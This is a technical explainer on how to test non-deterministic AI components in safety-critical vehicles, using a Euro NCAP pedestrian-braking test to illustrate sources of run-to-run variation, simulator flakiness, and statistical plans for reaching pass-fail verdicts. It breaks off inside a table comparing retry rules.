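# Testing non-deterministic AI components in safety-critical transport systems

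## What a pass-fail test assumes, and what an AI component changes

In approval testing, a manufacturer, laboratory or authority runs set tests on a vehicle or piece of equipment to find out whether it meets safety requirements. Cars, trains and aircraft all go through it because they are safety-critical, meaning that people can be hurt or killed if they fail. For road vehicles, some countries let manufacturers certify their own compliance. Others require type approval, an authority's decision that a type of vehicle or equipment meets the rules and may be sold or used. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), describes both routes.

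Engineers developed most of these tests for mechanical parts and for software whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Manufacturers now also install components that they build with machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from examples. Such a component can make a system non-deterministic, which means that the system gives different outcomes when a tester repeats a test under the same stated conditions. Its developers may also have tuned it, on purpose or not, to the published tests. In either case, a pass is less conclusive than it is for a brake disc.

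### The parts of a test

A conventional test starts from a requirement, such as "the car must brake for a pedestrian who enters its path". This is too general to test directly, so engineers turn it into test cases. Each test case fixes the inputs (speeds, positions, road surface, light) and a pass criterion, and the test cases for one function together form its test suite. The tester sets up the inputs, runs the test once or a few times, records what happens and compares it with what should have happened to reach a verdict. The test oracle is the rule, reference or person that determines whether an observed outcome is correct.

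In a brake test, the oracle, which supplies the expected result, is a specified stopping distance. For AI-based systems, the international guidelines in ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020) identify the oracle as the main difficulty, since testers struggle to determine the expected result and so cannot tell a pass from a fail. Everyone agrees that a car should not hit a pedestrian, but no regulation specifies the distance at which its camera software should have recognised a pedestrian half hidden by a pole, and two experts might well give different answers.

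Test cases are also few. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, 2025) describes conventional vehicle regulations as setting a test procedure with a handful of conditions and pass criteria for those conditions only. A car in service meets far more conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which its manufacturer declares it able to operate, and a test suite samples that range at a few points. Developers of complex systems therefore usually present test results as one part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

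### The running example: an adult from the far side

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests cars already on the market and publishes ratings. It is not an approval authority; *Euro NCAP* (2026), a notice from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), calls the scheme a voluntary safety rating. But its tests have the same parts as an approval test, and its public documents specify them to the centimetre, so one of these tests is a good example for calculations.

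The test is CPFA-50, short for Car-to-Pedestrian Farside Adult. An adult dummy runs across the car's path from the far side, across the oncoming lane. The 50 means that if the car did not react, it would hit the dummy at 50% of the car's width, the middle of its front. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the dummy's speed at 8 km/h and the car's at 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10. With five impact points, there are thirty combinations by day and thirty more at night. The running example uses the middle impact point in daylight, with the car travelling at 50 km/h.

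The track must be dry, the air between 5 and 40 °C, and the wind below 10 m/s, and the car may not drive into or away from direct sun. A run is valid only if, until the car's system first intervenes, the car stays within 5 cm of its line and at most 1 km/h above its set speed, and the dummy stays within 0.2 km/h of its set speed. Instruments record speeds, positions and accelerations at least a hundred times a second. The run ends when the car has stopped or touched the dummy, or when the dummy has left its path.

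The most important measurements are the moment when automatic braking begins, which the laboratory reads from the acceleration curve, and the impact speed, on which the score depends. Euro NCAP sorts results into colour bands from green, for no collision, down to red. For simplicity, the running example counts a run as a pass if the car does not touch the dummy and a fail if it does.

The manufacturer first submits a predicted colour for every combination, and Euro NCAP's laboratory then checks a few at random. For this scenario in daylight, it checks three from the core of the grid and two from its more demanding edge. If a plain run misses its predicted colour, the manufacturer may pay for two more, and both must succeed.

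According to Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the dummy starts 6.0 m from the impact point and accelerates over the first 1.5 m. It covers the remaining 4.5 m at full speed in about two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m. On the grippy surface that the protocol prescribes (a friction coefficient of at least 0.9), full braking from 50 km/h takes roughly 11 m, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up pressure. The car therefore has some 17 m, or 1.2 seconds, in which to detect the dummy, work out where it is heading and start to brake. If it starts braking a tenth of a second too late to stop short of the dummy's line, it reaches that line at about 18 km/h.

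### What the verdict takes for granted

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes safety assurance in general as stating requirements and assumptions, then verifying that the system functions correctly given those assumptions. In a pass-fail test, several of the assumptions usually go unwritten because they were close enough to true for older equipment.

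The most basic assumption is that the same input gives the same outcome. If it does, one run is enough. Test engineers have never expected exact agreement, so they allow for some scatter when they assess repeatability, which is how closely the results agree when one test is run again with the same system, equipment and procedure. Euro NCAP, for instance, grants a tolerance of 2 km/h when it compares a measured impact speed with the predicted colour. Such a tolerance works if results cluster around one value. It is of little use if the car stops cleanly in most runs but hardly brakes in one, which can happen when a perception component occasionally recognises the dummy late.

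Testers also assume that a result in one case holds for similar cases. If a car passes at 50 km/h, they infer that it would also pass at 43 km/h, or with a slightly taller pedestrian. This inference is justified for brakes because stopping distance grows smoothly with speed, so a car that can stop from 50 km/h can stop from 43. No comparable law covers the recognition of people in images, which is probably why Euro NCAP has drawn up official variations on CPFA-50. One adds a 12 cm thick traffic-light pole on a refuge in the middle of the road. Others add a stationary second pedestrian on the refuge or, at night, an oncoming car stopped in the next lane with its headlights on. These changes don't affect the brakes, but they may greatly affect software that has to detect a running person in a camera image.

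The remaining assumption is that nobody built the system around the test. Manufacturers have always known the tests in advance, and Fernández Llorca notes that they plan for the expected results during development. This does little harm with a brake test, since the practical way to pass is to fit good brakes. But Fernández Llorca warns that developers could tune a recognition system to respond to the standard dummies while it still fails on pedestrians with different clothes and a different appearance. The ITF report raises the same concern about known test scenarios and calls it overfitting, which means that a system closely matches the examples used to develop it and does worse on anything else. Euro NCAP's random choice of combinations helps against a manufacturer that prepares for only a few of them, but not against one that prepares for the whole published grid.

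### What a learned component is

In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as to brake if the radar reports an object closer than a set distance and the gap is closing. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples instead. To build one that detects pedestrians, developers choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values (its parameters, or weights), and collect street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training program runs the model on the images, compares its output with the markings and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The trained model finds most pedestrians in images that weren't used in training, although no line of code defines what a pedestrian is.

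Once trained, the function takes a new image and calculates an output such as "pedestrian, probability 0.93, at this position". Ullrich and colleagues distinguish the data used in development, which shape the weights, from the data received at runtime, which shape the behaviour. A tester on a track controls only the runtime data, and can vary them only as far as a dummy and a dry road allow.

A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change once testing and service begin. If a system keeps learning in service, a test result describes a version that may no longer exist a week later. Freezing avoids this, but runs can still differ because the images vary slightly each time and timing inside the car's computers can vary too. A developer may also later train the model further for a particular task. Ullrich and colleagues point out that this changes the weights and makes all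 earlier proofs and validations obsolete. Even a small update therefore raises the question of whether to re-test.

An automated vehicle can have learned components at several stages of its processing chain. In the running example, when the dummy sets off, perception uses the camera and radar signals to identify an adult moving at a certain place ahead. Prediction estimates where that adult will be in a second or two. Planning selects a response, in this case full braking, and control converts it into brake pressure. Fernández Llorca finds that AI is predominant in perception, in which he includes prediction, and in planning, but less so in control. A track test of the whole car tests all these stages together. The car may fail because it detected the dummy late or because the planner waited too long, and it may pass despite an error at one stage if another stage compensates for it.

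The same chain applies to other vehicles. On a train, perception may mean finding an obstacle on the track or reading a lineside signal; in an aircraft, it may mean finding the runway in a camera image during the approach. Driverless metros date back to the 1960s, according to the ITF report, but tunnels or barriers usually separate their lines from the surroundings, and a train does not need to recognise pedestrians if they cannot reach the track. Experts at the ITF's round table observed that railways are a simpler environment than roads but that a single crash or derailment could be far more serious, so the tolerance for flawed AI performance may be lower. A test suite that satisfies a car assessor may therefore not satisfy a rail assessor, even if the component is much the same.

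### What the tester has to settle

Suppose the car in the running example stops nine times and hits the dummy on the tenth run. Its pass probability, the chance that a given system passes a given test case on one run, is more useful than a single pass-fail verdict. One clean run does little to distinguish a car with a pass probability of 0.999 from one with 0.9, because both will usually pass. Software developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody changed the system or the test, and they often treat this as a fault in the test, to be repaired or ignored. Doing the same on a test track is dangerous, because the test may be sound and the varying results may reflect how the car behaves.

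When a manufacturer replaces a hand-written pedestrian detector with a learned one, the requirement stays the same, but the old test suite may not suit the new detector. That depends on which test cases relied on the inner workings of the old one. For example, a sparse grid of test points may have been enough only because the old detector behaved smoothly between them. Two techniques listed in the ISO/IEC guidelines can help. A back-to-back test gives two implementations of one function the same inputs and compares their outputs. The old detector can therefore act as a reference for the new one, although a disagreement does not by itself show which is wrong. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. If the dummy wears a red jacket instead of a blue one, the car should still brake, and a tester can check that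 without knowing exactly when it should brake.

A pass may also reflect familiarity with the test rather than ability. Test adaptation means that performance on known test cases exceeds performance on equally hard unknown ones, because the developers fitted the system to the known ones. Engineers who tune a detector every week against the published scenarios will produce some of it without meaning to. Testers can check for it with an undisclosed test, a test case that the developer has not seen before the assessment. The comparison works only if the undisclosed test is as hard as the known ones. If a car stops for the standard dummy by day but misses an unfamiliar one in fog, the second test may simply have been harder, and the tester cannot yet tell whether adaptation played a part.

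## Why repeated runs differ, and how to find the cause

A frozen model is deterministic, although people often explain differences between runs by saying that AI is not. The model's output comes from a long series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so the same image, processed in the same way, gives the same numbers every time. Flaherty makes the same point in *Getting to trust AI*, a trade-press article on uncrewed vehicles.

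If a car stops for the dummy nine times and hits it on the tenth run, something must have differed on that run. It may have been the images, the order or timing of the calculations, a random number the software drew, or the test equipment. Testers need to know which, because the remedies are very different. A simulator fault can be repaired and isn't evidence about the car, but camera noise will be present on every road, so the car has to cope with it.

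Developers write conventional safety software, such as the programs for airbag release and stability control, to strict requirements for deterministic behaviour. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) gives this as the reason flaky failures in such programs are rare, and why they are serious when they occur. A camera-based pedestrian-detection function takes in far more data and usually runs on faster, less predictable hardware, so repeated runs can differ for more reasons.

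### Inside the computer

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of a calculation can change its result. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1.

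A network adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each value it calculates. Adding them in a different order normally changes only the last digit or two of the sum. Most such changes have no effect on what the car does, but they matter when a value is very close to a threshold. If the software reports a pedestrian at a probability of 0.5 or more, a change from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999 delays braking until at least the next image.

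Rounding alone does not make two runs differ. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) call the belief that it does a common misconception in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. A rounded result may be slightly wrong, but the error is the same every time if the program, hardware, configuration and order of execution stay the same. For rounding to produce different results, something has to change the order, which can happen when the compiler settings change or the program moves from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor (GPU).

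Parallel execution can change the order of additions even on one machine. A GPU divides a long sum among many cores. In some programs, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which cores finish first. Batching (processing several inputs together) has a similar effect, because the software may divide the sums differently for a batch of one than for a batch of 64. A car that always processes the same number of camera images at once avoids this, but engineers who replay its recordings in large batches in a data centre may get slightly different outputs from those the car produced.

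Timing can differ even when every calculation gives an identical result. Flaherty lists several reasons why a GPU's run time varies. The GPU adjusts its voltage and clock speed to temperature and power supply, and the latest models may detect a failed operation and repeat it. Two chips sold as the same product can also differ, because manufacturers disable different regions of each chip, so data take different routes. Flaherty reports that, for these and other reasons, current advice in aviation is to use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the developer configures and can document.

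A delay of one millisecond can leave the planner working from the previous camera image. The camera, perception, planning and brake control usually run as separate processes that exchange messages. When the planner looks up the latest list of objects, it gets the new list if perception has finished and the previous one if it has not. At 20 images a second, the previous list is 50 milliseconds older, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m in that time. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list variable calculation times and message delays among the reasons why their test robot drove differently from run to run.

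Some software also varies by design. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving actions, can generate a planned path the way a chatbot generates a sentence. The model calculates a probability for each possible next step, and the software draws one at random. Other generative models start from random numbers and refine them into a path. In both cases the network is still a fixed function, but the random numbers are now part of its input. Engineers can repeat the draws by fixing the seed, the starting value from which a computer derives its random numbers. Alternatively, they can have the software always take the most probable step, but this may change how the car drives.

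Deliberate randomness is not new in transport or specific to neural networks. Valle and colleagues tested software from the lift manufacturer Orona that decides which lift answers each call. It uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Although the simulator was deterministic, the same passengers arriving at the same times could get different lifts when the engineers repeated the test.

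### On the track

A real camera records a slightly different image of the same scene each time, because the amount of light reaching each pixel fluctuates and the electronics add noise. The camera also isn't synchronised with the dummy. At 20 images a second, the dummy can move up to 11 cm between images, so the first image in which it is clearly moving shows it in a slightly different place on each run.

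The physical set-up also varies within limits that the protocol allows. In the running example, the dummy may run at anything from 7.8 to 8.2 km/h, so it takes between 1.98 and 2.08 seconds to cover the last 4.5 m. A car travelling at 51 km/h instead of 50 needs about 0.4 m more to stop. All of these runs count as valid repeats of the same test.

The definition of non-determinism refers to *stated* conditions because no protocol can state every condition, down to the noise in each pixel. The more precisely a protocol states the conditions, the less variation remains unexplained. Brake temperature, tyre wear and the position of a shadow usually vary too, but a laboratory can at least record those.

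### How a small difference becomes a collision

A test is open-loop if the software's output has no influence on its next input, and closed-loop if it does. In an open-loop test that shows a perception component a fixed film, a slightly different result for one image usually makes little difference to the result for the next. In a closed-loop test on a track, the car acts on each result. Braking changes the car's position, and so changes what the camera sees and the next decision.

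Suppose noise keeps the detector's score just below its threshold for one image. Braking begins 50 milliseconds later and 0.7 m closer to the dummy. If the car would otherwise have stopped right at the dummy's line, it now crosses that line at about 13 km/h, and whether it hits the dummy depends on where the dummy is at that moment. A car that normally starts braking 0.3 seconds earlier than it must would still stop in time, and the tester would see ten passes. The braking start time is worth recording on every run, including the passes, because it shows how much margin was left.

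Other road users add a second loop because they respond to the car. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, describe a simulated four-way junction where the test vehicle met a red car. In one run it got through safely, in another it hit the red car, and in a third the two blocked each other and neither could move. In another run, the test vehicle tried to force its way out of the deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to these outcomes, but they did not trace the chain of events step by step.

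In the later paper *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tried to measure how fast runs diverge. They recorded everything the driving software received and every command it gave, compared two runs of the same scenario item by item, and multiplied the similarities together. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the product fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving model, it was 95.4% after 120 seconds.

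The CARLA figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Twelve seconds at 20 steps a second give about 480 items, so an average similarity of 99.5% per item reduces the product to 10%. A product of numbers no greater than 1 also cannot rise as more are added, so the downward curve doesn't by itself prove that small differences grow. Chance and colleagues, who also used CARLA, provide better evidence. They found that a car's positions agreed to within a centimetre between runs until it hit a pedestrian, and then spread widely. About five seconds later, the positions of a second car, which was not involved in the collision, also began to diverge.

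### What the simulator adds

Developers run most of their tests in simulators, partly because they expect the results to be repeatable. The CARLA simulator uses the Unreal Engine, a game engine. Games have to look smooth, but it doesn't matter if a crash turns out slightly differently the second time. Some engines adjust the length of their time steps to the speed of the computer.

Chance and colleagues measured how much of the variation in CARLA comes from the simulator alone. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints 10 cm apart at a T-junction, with no driving AI. The researchers repeated each of six tests 1,000 times with a fixed time step, while running other programs to vary the processor load from 0 to 95%. They calculated the standard deviation of each car's or pedestrian's position across the repeats at every moment of each test, and reported the largest value. They considered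 a deviation of up to 1 cm acceptable.

| Test | Largest deviation, all conditions | Largest deviation, load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | practically zero | practically zero |

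The 59 cm matters little for a test like the running example, because it arises after the car has hit the pedestrian, when the result is already decided. The 7 cm is more relevant because it appeared without any collision, when the processors were busy, and a few centimetres can decide whether the car hits the pedestrian. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the spread at 75% load but did not eliminate it. In earlier trials, the engine's own determinism settings had made no significant difference.

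Rare deviations are easy to miss. In one early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stops after 100 runs would see no large deviation about 74% of the time. Chance and colleagues advise looking at the largest deviation because an average would hide the three outliers.

The 2025 study by Osikowicz and colleagues tested a driving AI in simulation, with the model frozen and its randomness controlled. It ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and 40 of them (31%) gave varying results. None of the 200 MetaDrive scenarios did. The later study used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short routes, each with one critical event. It found that 96 of these scenarios (44%) gave varying results, as did 3 of 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios.

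These percentages can overstate how often a test's verdict flipped, because the researchers counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs. A scenario in which the car hit one vehicle in the first run and two in the second would count, although the car failed both times. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied a good deal, while the number with pedestrians hardly varied in either study. For a simple pedestrian test in light traffic, the problem is probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

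In the most erratic scenario of the 2025 study, a software bug caused the car to pass through a street barrier on every run. The driving looked the same each time, but CARLA reported anything from zero to five collisions. The test oracle was unreliable, but a tester who looked only at the verdicts would have blamed the driving software.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found similar variation in a study of two simulators and five test set-ups. Valle and colleagues, citing these results, report that soft flakiness (roughly, a score that changes between runs) affected between 4% and 68% of the tests, depending on the set-up, and hard flakiness (a verdict that changes between runs) affected up to 74%. This range is so wide that a laboratory has to measure its own simulator rather than adopt a figure from the literature.

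Runs may differ even with a fixed seed. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA still move at random. If one pedestrian wanders into the place where another should appear, the second never appears, and CARLA does not record how many it created. Chance and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between runs for pedestrians that followed prescribed routes. A crossing-pedestrian test should therefore script the pedestrian's path.

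Different simulators can also give different results for the same test, which is a separate problem from variation between runs. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping model on the same 70 m road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They then built a method to search for tests that fail in several simulators. On average, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in other simulators, compared with 47% when the search used a single simulator.

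More than half of the failures from a single simulator may thus be artefacts of that simulator. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real, if the others leave out the effect that causes it. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared CARLA with a simpler simulator in a pedestrian braking scenario. In CARLA, the software had to find the pedestrian in simulated laser-scanner data, while the simpler simulator gave it the pedestrian's true position. The simpler simulator was 1.8 times as fast, but it cannot reveal a failure that begins with a missed detection. Agreement between simulators is good evidence only if each one models the part of the system that might fail.

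### Tracing the difference to its source

Testers who see varying results should start by replaying the recorded sensor data from the failed run, with the original time stamps, through the car's complete software several times. This eliminates variation from the track, sensor noise and feedback. If the output is identical every time, the software is repeatable for that input, and the cause of the failure lies in the sensor data. The testers can then replay a successful run and look for the first image on which the two runs differ in a way that matters. If the outputs differ between replays of the same data, the computer is at least one source of variation.

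In that case, they hold everything they can constant, including the random seeds, the software versions, the compiler settings and the individual chip. They also stop other programs that compete for the processor. If the variation disappears, they let the items vary again, one at a time, until it returns. For simulators, Chance and colleagues likewise recommend varying one source at a time while holding the others constant. They also suggest testing the memory beforehand, since a faulty memory chip can produce almost any symptom.

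If some variation remains, the testers run the model alone, on one stored image at a time, with no messages between processes. If the outputs are now identical, the model was probably not the cause, and the testers should check the timing of the messages. If the outputs still differ in the last digits, the order of summation probably varies between runs. Larger differences suggest a random draw without a fixed seed.

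Closing the loop in a simulator makes sense only after that. It is needed because once the software brakes earlier or later than it did in the recorded drive, the recorded images no longer show what the car would have seen. In a closed loop, testers can use the method from the later study by Osikowicz and colleagues. They record the alternating observations and actions of two runs and find the first item that differs. If it is an observation, the simulator delivered different data even though everything before was identical. If it is an action, the driving model responded differently to the same data.

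All 220 CARLA scenarios in that study diverged, and in 217 of them the first difference was in one of the first three observations, within about 0.15 simulated seconds. The likely cause is the way CARLA sets up a scenario, which a developer may be able to repair. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, and in nine of these the driving model was the first to differ. The method finds only the first difference. Once the observations have diverged, a later difference in the actions may come from the data or from the model, so a driving model that was never the first to differ may still be non-deterministic.

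Next, the testers replace the AI with a scripted controller that brakes at a fixed point, regardless of sensor input. In a simulator this takes a few lines of code, and on a track a driving robot can press the pedal. Any remaining spread comes from the rig, meaning everything around the AI: the simulator or track, the dummy, the brakes and the measuring instruments.

Finally, they compare the spreads. Suppose the car's stopping position has a standard deviation of 25 cm with the AI and 5 cm with the script. If the variations from the AI and the rig are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the AI contributes √(25² − 5²), or about 24.5 cm. The rig accounts for only 4% of the variance. If the standard deviation with the script were 20 cm instead, the AI would contribute 15 cm and the rig would account for 64% of the variance. The laboratory would do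 better to improve its equipment before drawing conclusions about the car.

The subtraction is only a first estimate, because the two sources are rarely fully independent. Unlike a scripted controller, which ignores the camera, the AI can react to a dummy that starts slightly late or stands in a different light, and may turn a tiny variation in the rig into a large one in the result. If the spread is much larger with the AI than with the scripted controller, testers can conclude that the AI creates or amplifies variation, and the replays help to tell which. Testers can also replace the perception component with the pedestrian's true position to find out whether the variation enters through perception or later.

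Long scenarios make this harder because each extra second gives the runs another chance to diverge. Valle and colleagues adapted a technique called delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing test step by step and keeps each shorter version that still fails. Because results vary between runs, one run isn't enough to tell whether a shorter version still fails, so they repeat the runs and compare the failures statistically. In their lift and robot tests, the shortened versions often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. In the running example, an engineer might cut the approach along the test track and start the simulation three seconds before the expected impact.

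### What forced determinism achieves and what it hides

Developers can remove much of this variation. Many machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of summation. This mode reduces speed because cores must wait for one another or the program has to use a slower method. The slowdown depends on the network and the chip, so developers have to measure it on the hardware that will go into the car. They can also fix the seeds, run processes in a set order and use a simulator that advances only when every component has finished its step.

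Making runs deterministic is well worth the effort for finding faults. An engineer who can reproduce a collision exactly can stop the simulation just before it, inspect every value, change one line of code and see whether the collision still happens. Determinism also makes updates easier to examine. If the old version gives the same output on every replay and the new version gives a different one, the update caused the change.

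The same set-up provides almost no evidence of safety. If engineers fix everything and get a thousand clean stops, they have only repeated one run a thousand times. A car with a pass probability of 0.9 will probably pass the first run, and every repeat will then give the same result. In service, noise, delays and differences between pedestrians return. Even a car with a deterministic computer receives a different image every time, and a detector close to its threshold will still detect the pedestrian on one run and miss them on the next.

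If the deterministic mode is active only during the test, the laboratory assesses a system with different timing, and possibly different driving decisions, from the one customers will use. A manufacturer that relies on the mode for its test results should leave it on in service or show by comparison that it makes no difference.

A flaky simulator is a poor source of test variation. The scatter from an overloaded processor has no connection with the scatter from low sun or a worn brake pad, and nobody can adjust or replay it. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend that any intended randomness come from explicit seeds. In the running example, engineers would first remove the accidental variation, then deliberately add camera noise, message delays and differences in the dummy's speed, with a new seed for each run. Each seed gives a different run that they can replay exactly. They should base the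 amount of noise on measurements taken on the track and in the car, because too little noise will make the car look more consistent than it is.

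## Repeating a test and reaching a verdict

Some variation between runs remains even after engineers have fixed a faulty simulator or an overloaded computer. Testers therefore assume that the car has a certain probability of passing each test case, and repeat the run to estimate it. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, likewise advises testers of machine learning systems in general to measure the actual probabilities, and warns that a single unexpected result does not necessarily mean that the system has failed.

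A car that hits a dummy on a test track has clearly failed that run, but the tester needs more runs to find out how often such a collision happens.

### Why single runs mislead in both directions

Suppose the car in the running example fails 10% of its runs. A tester who requires three clean runs in a row will still pass it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

With a large test suite, the opposite error becomes likely. A car that passes each of 100 independent tests 99% of the time passes all of them in only 37% of sweeps (0.99^100). If the tester repeats a failed sweep, any failures will probably be in different tests, and engineers may spend weeks looking for a fault in test cases where the car does no worse than in the rest.

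Another car might pass 99 of the tests every time and fail the remaining one every time. After one sweep, the two cars can have identical results. The tester can tell them apart by repeating the failed test ten times. The first car has a 90% chance of passing all ten runs, while the second will fail all ten.

### What a series of clean runs proves

Let q be the car's failure probability in one test case, which is 1 minus its pass probability. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The higher q is, the less likely such a series becomes. To find an upper limit for q, the tester looks for the value at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

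(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the upper bound at 95% confidence. If the true failure probability were higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing n runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just below 10% |
| 59 | just below 5% |
| 299 | just below 1% |
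| 2,995 | just below 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If a laboratory calculates such bounds for many cars, the true failure probability will be at or below the bound at least 95% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of how often the car fails, since a car that never fails would also produce ten clean runs.

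The same reasoning works after a failure, although the equation has no simple solution. If the car stops nine times and hits the dummy once, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39% and the corresponding lower bound is 0.5%, so the observed rate of 10% is a very rough estimate. To get the upper bound below 5%, the tester needs 59 runs if none fails, 93 if one fails and 124 if two fail.

ETSI also mentions Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester initially treats every failure probability as equally likely, ten clean runs give a 95% probability that the true value is below 24%, which is close to the 26% in the table. A manufacturer with good simulation results could start from a more favourable assumption and would need fewer track runs. But the verdict would depend on that assumption, so the assessor would have to agree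 to it first.

Repeating a test takes a long time even in simulation. The CARLA scenarios that Foster and colleagues ran took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. At 13 minutes a run, 299 runs of one test case take 65 hours on one computer, and the thirty daylight combinations in the running example's grid take about 81 days. Several computers can share the simulations, but on a test track the laboratory has to set up the car and the dummy for every run.

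### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A tester can pass a car that is not good enough or fail one that is. The first error puts pedestrians at risk, and the second delays the manufacturer and costs it money. To calculate how likely each error is, the tester has to define a good car and a bad car. For illustration, a good car here fails 1% of runs and a bad car fails 10%. An authority would have to choose its own figures, taking into account how often the situation arises in service.

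The plans in the next table allow different numbers of failures, but each passes a bad car slightly less than 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Runs | Bad car passes | Good car fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 25% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects a quarter of the good cars. Allowing one or two failures does not increase the risk to pedestrians if the tester adds enough runs. The longer plans mainly protect the manufacturer from having good cars rejected.

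Many assessments don't specify these risks. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose main product tests software by feeding it automatically generated inputs. Assessors could use the product to certify the security of medical devices, but the certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough. Individual testers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

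### Stopping early

A fixed plan wastes runs when the answer is clear early. If the car hits the dummy in four of the first six runs, the laboratory has little reason to complete the other 55. In a sequential test, the tester checks after every run whether there is enough evidence for a verdict, using limits set in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the version described here in the 1940s.

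After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the car is bad by their probability if it is good. A clean stop has a probability of 0.90 with a bad car and 0.99 with a good one, so each clean stop multiplies this ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Each collision multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a good car and a 5% risk of passing a bad one, the car fails once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes once it falls to 1/19.

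Taking logarithms turns this into a points system that a tester can use on the track. The score starts at 0. Each clean stop subtracts 1 point, and each collision adds 24, because about 24 clean stops cancel the factor of 10 from one collision. The car passes if the score reaches −31 and fails if it reaches +31 or above.

A car that never hits the dummy passes after 31 runs. A car that stops nine times and hits the dummy on the tenth run has 24 − 9 = 15 points, and testing continues. If it hits the dummy again on or before run 19, it fails. If it has no further collisions, it passes after another 46 clean stops, at run 56.

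With these rounded points, a bad car passes about 5% of the time and a good car fails about 2% of the time. These risks are almost the same as in the fixed 61-run plan, but the sequential test needs only 39 runs on average for a good car and 24 for a bad one. Cars in between need the most runs. A car that fails 4% of runs needs about 50 on average and sometimes far more, so the laboratory should decide in advance on a maximum number of runs and the verdict if a car reaches it.

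The savings depend on following the rules set at the start. If a tester plans three runs and adds more only because the result was disappointing, the risks calculated for that plan no longer apply.

Valle and colleagues save runs in a similar way when they shorten failing tests. Repeating every shortened version many times was too slow for long simulations, so their faster method provisionally accepts a promising version and repeats the runs only when statistical confirmation is needed.

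### Rules for mixed results

Many laboratories can do only a few runs per test case and need a simple rule for mixed results. One rule in the table uses a single run and the others use at most three, but cars of different quality get very different results under them.

| Rule | Car fails 1% of runs | Car fails 10% of runs | Car fails 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | passes 99% of the time | 90% | 50% |
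| All of three runs must pass | 97% | 73% | 12.5% |
| Two of three must pass | over 99.9% | 97% | 50% |
| First run passes or, if not, the next two both do | over 99.9% | 98% | 62.5% |
| Repeat until one passes, up to three times | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 87.5% |

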